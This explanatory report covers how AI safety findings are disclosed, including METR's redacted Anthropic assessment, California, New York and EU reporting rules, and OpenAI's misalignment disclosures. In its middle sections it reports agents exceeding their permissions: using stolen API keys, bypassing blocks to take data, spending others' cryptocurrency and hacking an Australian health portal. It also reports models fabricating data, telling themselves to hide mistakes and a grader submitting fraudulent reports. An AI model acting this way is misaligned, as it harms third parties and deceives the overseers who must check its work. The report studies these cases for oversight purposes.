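On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and this time the redactions affected the central evidence. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

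Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR explained in its summary of the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could or could not discuss. It found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

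According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the missing material included more detailed estimates of the acceleration. It also included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Bottlenecks matter because a shortage of computing power or data could stop AI from accelerating research any further. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but said that its understanding of the question had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in its answer. Without the missing analysis, readers cannot check METR's reasoning.

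ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish explained Anthropic's decision. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about.

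This argument is stronger than an appeal to trade secrecy alone, because if a few techniques account for most of the acceleration, publishing them could help every other developer speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to which redaction. Anthropic could let a second evaluator test METR's interpretation against the complete evidence without giving the techniques to rivals.

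Readers can still check some of the work. METR published the rate at which scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results were improving, which had been 1.9 times as high since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The published results included several unreleased models under codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi noted that, from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, but had otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models made that argument much harder to sustain.

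The benchmark scores show that models improved faster, but not why. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for only 40%, it would be 1.6 times as fast. Knowing which estimate is right would help predict whether better models will keep speeding up research, but readers have to rely largely on METR to judge. In published staff surveys, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these quick, informal answers very weak evidence.

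METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximising transparency by default, so that readers can assess an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can replicate it where feasible. METR explained the limits of its work clearly, but nobody outside Anthropic could replicate the most important parts.

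Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's work, but it did not stop METR from publishing criticism. In a separate review published the same day, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR concluded that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

### Researchers without an access agreement

Many researchers study released models through ordinary accounts. They have seen no company secrets and do not have to show anyone a draft before publishing. But their access depends on the developer's terms of use, and the developer can suspend their accounts or, in some cases, threaten legal action.

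In a 2024 open letter, a group of researchers asked AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* announced the letter, which concerned independent evaluation of proprietary systems, particularly those with millions of users. The researchers proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who investigated its models responsibly. The technical one would protect their access, because a company that promised not to sue could still suspend an account or limit how many questions it can send, as AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* pointed out.

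The legal protection would cover only researchers who followed the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, its rules for how outsiders should report flaws. These policies commonly ask researchers to report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay for reports and may require silence in return. So researchers who have signed no access agreement may still accept limits on publication in exchange for money or legal safety.

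Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that lets attackers steal customers' data, because early publication would help them, but it makes less sense for some findings about a model's behaviour. If a researcher discovers that a chatbot becomes more willing to deceive its user during long conversations, the company may not know how to fix it, and users could protect themselves better if they knew. If the company wrote its policy only for software flaws, the researcher may not know whether the policy covers the finding, or whether publishing it would forfeit the policy's protection.

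### Laws and bills on independent evaluation

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose the extent of their involvement when it releases a new frontier model. The statute does not entitle outside evaluators to enter the company or to publish what they find there.

Some members of Congress have proposed stronger oversight. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who called OpenAI's Hugging Face incident a potential catalyst for legislation, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. He also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Both were still bills when The Indian Express described them shortly after METR published its investigation. For an evaluator, such a law's rules on publication would matter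 as much as its rules on access, because a right to inspect a developer is of limited use to the public if the developer can keep the results secret.

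## When must safety findings be disclosed?

Nearly every duty to disclose safety findings falls on the company, though its researchers run the tests and write many of the reports. A researcher who discovers something dangerous may have to tell a manager, but usually has no duty to tell anyone else. Whether the company discloses the finding depends on its promises and on laws in California, New York and the European Union. Many of the reports these laws require go to an authority that keeps them confidential.

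### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Companies report test results in the system cards that accompany new models. A risk report assesses the danger from a company's models more broadly, often including models that only its staff use. A safety framework explains in advance which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR sorted the frameworks' contents into nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for the model's files and conditions for halting development. Publishing test results is not a separate element. The closest is accountability, which METR describes as oversight from inside and outside the company.

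In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal obligations in California and Europe, OpenAI promises to document its risk assessments in a report on each model covered, and to publish details in a system card or elsewhere when the model launches. Every six months it will decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model at least as safe as a comparable one. The exception for an upcoming release saves work on a model that is about to become outdated, but people may keep using the old model for months afterwards.

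OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes also go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The framework doesn't name anyone who must approve the text of a system card. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, so a researcher can start the incident process. OpenAI then decides whether the law requires a report and whether to tell anyone else.

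When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with some redactions. Under the previous version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Google DeepMind promised less in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which was current in December 2025. If a model reached one of the framework's danger thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim" to share information with the appropriate government authorities, but not necessarily with the public.

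### California's requirements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

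Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. If a company redacts anything, it must keep the unredacted version for five years, which would let an investigator check whether the redaction was justified.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If a researcher found that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to suicidal users, the statute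 would not require the company to mention the finding in its system card, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents, even if the advice might kill many people over a year.

Most of the incidents that a company must report involve actual harm. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control or by theft of or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The exception is deception of the kind that Ines found, which can count before anyone is hurt. The usual report is due within 15 days. If the company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

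The statute does not give the researcher who ran a risk assessment the right to approve the company's summary of it. The statute's ban on misleading statements applies to the summary, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A researcher with reasonable cause to think the company has broken the ban can report it to the attorney general. The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. A researcher could use it, but the statute does not list that office among the recipients of protected disclosures.

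### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Both laws require developers to publish a safety framework and to file reports that only the authorities see.

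The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of them: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

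Companies that sign the Code also write a detailed safety framework and a report on each covered model for the AI Office, but the public gets less. For example, OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code.

| What the company must provide | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Permanently on the company's website; material changes within 30 days | The public |
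| California: transparency report | By the model's release | The public, with redactions |
| California: summary of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
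| New York, from 2027: safety incident | 72 hours | The state |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days from awareness | AI Office and national authorities |

An employee who discovers an incident does not break any of these rules by failing to report it to the authorities, even if the company misses its deadline.

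### OpenAI's rules for reporting misbehaving models

Much of what safety researchers find is alarming but has not yet injured anyone. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials knew about this but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

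OpenAI also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but agreed that posts on an abandoned wiki did not clearly fit any of the code's categories. The law left a gap, but OpenAI could still have told the public voluntarily.

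Until then, OpenAI had sometimes held back cases so that it could publish them together or add them to a system card, according to Kobie's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This can give readers more context, but it ties when a finding is published to the timing of a product launch. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

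On 16 September OpenAI adopted voluntary rules for disclosing misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. The safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs.
3. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12.
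4. A larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.
5. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but is overruled, can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI's disclosure rules cover models in development and testing as well as released ones. A case can qualify for disclosure even if it harmed nobody and is not part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI gives priority to new ways that misalignment arises, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety. It may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but security concerns and legal obligations can delay the details.

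Under these rules, researchers can make the company consider a finding, which is more than the statutes give them, but they still cannot publish it if senior leaders refuse. The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. A manager could have called the wiki posts familiar behaviour in September as easily as in the spring, although that decision would be harder to defend now. OpenAI said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

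### The 19 published cases

OpenAI released six reports alongside the new rules and had 19 cases on its disclosure page by 16 October. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one of the first six reports, a user asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model searched public code repositories for exposed API keys (passwords that let one program use another) and used one of the keys without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source.

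Another report concerned instructions that models wrote to themselves. An AI agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so that it can continue after running out of space for text. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions, including some to ignore its normal constraints. During training, many copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, told themselves to conceal mistakes from the user.

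The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June. OpenAI classed two as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after finding a way around a block. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In the other, a model looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them.

A third model bought something using a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that anybody could steal them because the wallet's details were public.

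The table shows how long after the events some of the reports appeared.

| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI published it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models uploaded files to public websites, in one case to cite them as a source | October 2025 and January 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 11 and 8 months |
| Agents shared a workbook through public websites despite instructions to use only local files | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 5 months |
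| A model took hospital bed data from a government website | June 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | 4 months |
| A model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | 16 weeks |
| An AI model used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation | 6 October 2026 | By 16 October 2026 | 10 days at most |

Forlini gives January as the date of the earliest case, but Fried and Sabin report that the file uploads began in October 2025.

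OpenAI did not know about some of the incidents for most of this time. It discovered three of the four June cases only in August or September, so a rule requiring publication soon after discovery would not have made them public before then, but better monitoring would have. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for misalignment, and blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The short delay for the October case is encouraging, but one case is too few to show that the new rules work.

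The 19 cases also don't show how often models misbehave. OpenAI warned that the first six were individual instances and did not reflect the overall frequency. A company that reports many incidents might have unusually dangerous models, or it might look for problems and publish them unusually often. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

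### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about a break-in caused a diplomatic dispute. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance programme. After the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent hacked in.

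Documents released in the Australian parliament in November record what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled them into a timeline.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
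| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". After recording the incident, it took at least 29 days to email the agency. The size of the review helps to explain the first delay but not the second. The government also contributed to the delay, as it had not noticed the intrusion itself, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

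Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files.

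SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because the damage was limited, nobody died or was injured, and the agent evaded an Australian agency's controls rather than OpenAI's monitoring. If the incident had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The report would have gone to California's emergency office, and the statute does not require that office to warn a foreign government.

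The rules that OpenAI adopted six days after the email would not have guaranteed a faster warning either. They set targets for publication but not for telling the victim, and complex cases involving third parties generally go through the longer investigation. Publication can reasonably wait while a victim repairs a flaw that others could exploit, but that doesn't justify delaying the warning to the victim, because Services Australia could not begin repairs until someone told it about the flaw.

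An OpenAI researcher who saw the record on 12 August had no personal duty under SB 53 or the EU rules to call Canberra. Calling without permission could have breached the researcher's duty of confidentiality. The victim therefore depended on the company to authorise the warning.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months, and let an outside evaluator examine it, before having to publish anything about the model. California receives summaries about internal use but must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

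*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., April 2026) proposes a list of what developers should reveal. The paper argues that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which information about internal use companies should disclose or make public. The proposal covers models that do "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining important infrastructure. It includes publicly released models, because they may have much more access and freedom inside the company than outside it.

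| Category | Examples of what the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; differences from public models; share of internal computing for running models that goes to these models |
| Use | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; whether staff have tested if a model can fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests |
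| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond |

Outsiders could learn much more from some of these figures than from a general assurance of safety. For example, if human experts review 90% of the changes a model makes to the training process, a harmful change usually has to get past a person, but if they review only 5%, safety depends almost entirely on automated checks. The proposal would therefore help readers estimate how much damage a misbehaving model could do before anyone noticed, even if the company had not yet recorded an incident.

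Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that disclosure has drawbacks. Details of computing use could reveal a company's research strategy, and news that it was shifting resources to internal AI research could push rivals to do the same. Information about safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggested that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. A company could also delay publishing some facts, such as which family of models an internal system belongs to. To limit the burden, it could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

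The proposal would give the public more information than SB 53 does, but the most useful details might still reach only a few people. It places the duties on developers, so a researcher who measured how often humans review a model's changes would not gain a right to publish the number.

### Do disclosure duties discourage companies from looking for problems?

A company can report only what it knows. If each discovery brings bad publicity and scrutiny from regulators, managers may fund fewer searches or tell staff not to write down their suspicions. OpenAI's experience in Australia illustrates this incentive. The company searched its old records, found the breach and eventually reported it, then faced a rebuke from the prime minister, a government investigation and stronger political support for an Australian AI safety law. If OpenAI had never searched, it might have avoided all of this, because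 the agency had not detected the break-in.

Charnock and colleagues also considered the worry that reports on internal use could damage a developer's reputation. They accepted that summaries cannot remove this risk, because regulators may still dislike what they learn. But they argued that finding concerning uses is in the developer's interest, since the developer can fix them before they lead to a serious accident or legal action. This argument is persuasive when the company itself would suffer from the accident, but weaker when the harm falls on outsiders who may never discover the cause.

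Disclosure rules can reduce the incentive to avoid looking for incidents by requiring developers to publish how much they monitored as well as what they found. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year, spread evenly across their agents' work. One monitors 90% of that work and finds 18 incidents, while the other monitors 10% and finds two. If they publish only the number of incidents found, the more careful developer looks nine times as dangerous. If they also publish the share of work they monitored, readers can divide 18 by 0.9 and two by 0.1 to estimate 20 incidents for each.

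Real estimates would be less reliable because monitors miss some incidents, companies may watch their riskiest work most closely, and an estimate based on two incidents is very uncertain. But a developer that monitored 10% of its agents' work would have to say so, and could no longer present a short list of incidents as evidence of safety. The proposal on internal use covers similar information, including which behaviours a company monitors and how it has tested its safeguards.

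SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. But the company chooses how thoroughly to check for this, and the statute sets no minimum share of agents' work that the company must monitor.

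## How are the duties justified?

Developers and their defenders give seven main reasons for restricting what researchers publish. Each is a good reason for some restriction, but a reason that justifies delaying a paper by two months may not justify suppressing it. The table shows which duty each reason best supports and where the reason stops applying.

| Reason | Duty it best supports | When it stops applying |
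|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | Redaction of dangerous details, or silence if the idea itself is dangerous | When defences exist or the information is already widespread |
| Security | Delay, with redaction if no fix is possible | When engineers have fixed the flaw |
| Trade secrets | Silence about a technique, or an embargo | When rivals have the technique or it has lost its value |
| Privacy | Redaction of identifying details | Possibly never |
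| Legal privilege | Silence about legal advice | Usually when the client gives up the protection |
| Scientific accuracy | Review | When reviewers have commented and the author has replied |
| Trust within the company | Silence about colleagues' confidential remarks | Gradually, after the researcher leaves |

The first five reasons cannot justify a ban on criticism, because someone who calls a company's public safety framework too weak reveals no dangerous detail, security flaw, trade secret, private data or legal advice. Accuracy and trust come closer to justifying such a ban.

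### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the standard account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to encourage others to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent idea that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

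Safety research can create data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. Suppose researchers test whether a model can help someone make a toxin. The instructions the model writes are a data hazard, and the discovery that a cheap kind of training makes models much better at the task is an idea hazard. A survey that picks out the most useful published papers on the toxin could be an attention hazard.

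The strongest argument for caution is that a company can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues made this point in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how AI companies could handle dangerous findings. Redaction is enough for most data hazards, because a report can give the model's score and leave out the instructions it produced. With an idea hazard, the idea may be the whole finding, so the company may have to keep it from the public, but it could still tell a government or another developer.

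Bostrom's category of information hazards, however, covers much more than danger to the public. It includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property, and an "embarrassment hazard", which covers damage to reputation. A company could therefore correctly call almost any unwelcome disclosure an information hazard, so it is more useful to ask who the disclosure would harm.

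Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Suppressing information can also draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

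*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines how easily attackers and defenders can use a published finding. Publication adds little danger if attackers would have discovered the information anyway or lack the skill to apply it. It helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Defenders benefit if the finding is new to them, a fix exists and they can spread it easily.

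Disclosing software flaws usually favours defenders, because engineers can often write a patch within weeks and many devices install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners to change the locks building by building.

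The table uses invented numbers for both cases. It measures the danger by multiplying the number of hostile groups that know the method by the number of systems still vulnerable to it.

| Case | Groups that know | Vulnerable systems | Opportunities for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, unpublished | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Software flaw, published with a patch | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Master-key method, unpublished | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
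| Master-key method, published | 100 | 950 | 95,000 |

In both cases, publication gives the method to ten times as many groups. It still cuts the danger from the software flaw by 80%, because nearly everyone installs the patch, but it makes the danger from the master-key method 9.5 times as great, because hardly anyone changes their locks. With these numbers, publication improves security only if fewer than 100 systems stay vulnerable.

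Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can hardly stop recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, and said that their framework should be only one input to a decision.

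Their main argument concerns deliberate misuse of AI, whereas many safety findings concern models that misbehave without anyone asking them to. In an appendix, they noted that the key remedy for unintended harm is to fix the technology. This often favours publication. For example, if a developer discovers that a common training method teaches models to conceal mistakes, publishing the finding would help criminals little, but it would let every other developer that uses the method check its own models.

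Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that someone else would soon publish a dangerous result anyway. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer can use the same test to avoid unnecessary secrecy. If it wants to withhold evidence of a fault in its model, it can ask whether it would want its competitors to do the same.

### Security and trade secrets

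The security argument concerns the developer's own systems, such as the software that monitors its AI agents. A public report on a flaw in that software could show an intruder how to exploit it. The report could also end up in the training data of a later model, which might then use it against the monitor. This is a strong reason to delay publication until engineers have fixed the flaw, but a weaker reason for permanent silence, which would also remove some of the pressure to fix it.

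Every additional person who knows a secret might also leak it. Wasil and colleagues imagined employees who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If 500 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. For 100 people the same formula gives 39%. (Their paper says 60%, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.)

By this formula, telling six outside evaluators a secret that 500 employees already know raises the chance of a leak only from 91.8% to 92.1%. If only 20 employees know it, the chance rises from 9.5% to 12.2%. The argument for excluding evaluators is therefore strongest for a company's most closely held secrets. Evaluators can also take precautions to reduce the risk. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses.

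Trade secrets matter because a rival can copy in weeks what a developer spent years and a great deal of money discovering. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that let staff publish whatever they liked could lose that protection. There is also a safety argument for secrecy. Wasil and colleagues argued that a larger lead gives the leading developer more time for safety research, although they acknowledged that this depends on the developer being responsible.

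These arguments support keeping a technique secret, or an embargo like Google DeepMind's if the technique will soon lose its value. They do little to justify hiding the results of safety tests. A rival cannot build a better model by learning that another developer's model lies to its users. That developer may lose customers if the results are published, but the cause would be a fault in its product rather than someone taking its ideas.

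### Privacy and legal privilege

Safety researchers sometimes read logs of real conversations, in which people may discuss their illnesses, their employers or crimes they have committed. A user who accepts that a company checks conversations for danger has not agreed to appear in a research paper. The duty to protect that user is strong and may never expire, but researchers can usually meet it by removing names and other identifying details. Some incidents are so unusual that any description would identify the person or business involved, and researchers may then need to ask permission or report only the general pattern.

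Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The best argument for it is that companies would be less willing to ask lawyers whether they were breaking the law if the answers could become public. Publishing the advice can also end the protection and help the company's opponents in court.

The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that a monitor missed half of all sabotage attempts, the email may be privileged, but the test result is not. Companies can be tempted to label more material as privileged than the rule covers. Google may have had a legal reason for marking its objections to Timnit Gebru's paper "privileged and confidential", but the label made scientific review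 harder.

### Scientific accuracy and trust

A false alarm from a developer's own researcher can do more damage than one from an outsider, because readers assume that the researcher has seen the evidence. Company reviewers may also know something about a model's training that explains a strange result. These are good reasons for review, preferably with written comments and a deadline. They do not justify requiring the company's approval, since an author who disagrees with a reviewer can publish the reviewer's objection alongside the result. They also do not justify a ban on criticism, because much criticism is accurate, the company can reply to the rest, and defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods. If accuracy is the real motive, reviewers should be as strict with papers that are favorable to the company as with unfavorable ones.

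Trust matters because safety researchers rely on colleagues to tell them about problems early. If a researcher leaks what an engineer said in confidence, managers may stop inviting the safety team to meetings, and the team may learn of the next failure too late to help. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers in 2026, saying they had broken "the trust essential to our work".

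Of the seven reasons, this one comes closest to justifying a ban on criticism, since executives may well be less candid with a colleague who attacks them in public. But the argument weakens once the critic has left and no longer attends the company's meetings, so it cannot justify a lifetime ban. Employees also need to trust the company. Understanding AI pointed out that a company that had fired people for raising concerns would have strong incentives not to admit it, so the remaining staff could not rely on OpenAI's assurances alone.

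### Three early policies

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it still released most of its research. The Charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. It set no criteria for withholding a paper and did not specify who would decide.

OpenAI acted on the idea in February 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that partial publication was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the architecture, size,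 training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The Charter had given only safety and security as reasons to publish less. But OpenAI has kept at least part of the Charter's other promise by publishing a good deal of safety research, including reports on misbehavior by its own models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a stricter rule in November 2018. Nate Soares, who then led it, announced in *2018 Update* that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI worried that a better understanding of how to build safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. It also wanted its researchers to think freely, without considering at every step whether an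 idea was safe to share.

MIRI said in a December 2020 strategy update that its undisclosed research had largely failed to meet its leaders' hopes. MIRI later shifted its main effort to public communication and policy. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since most ambitious research fails. But outsiders could not point out mistakes during the work, and they learned little from the dead ends.

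In July 2022, Conjecture, a London AI company, published an internal policy on information hazards, aimed at information that could speed up the development of more capable AI. It divided projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only a specified group could know about a private one. Deliberate leaking could lead to dismissal. Conjecture still published some research on the internal workings of models. Outsiders can't judge how well the policy worked, because they don't know which discoveries it kept secret or whether any were dangerous.

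Neither MIRI nor Conjecture had a popular product, so they had little to gain commercially from keeping quiet about a product's failures. The leading developers now make the same argument, that publishing can be hazardous, with much more money at stake.

### Model architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of computations that turns its input into its output. It is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and it limits how much reasoning the model can do without producing text.

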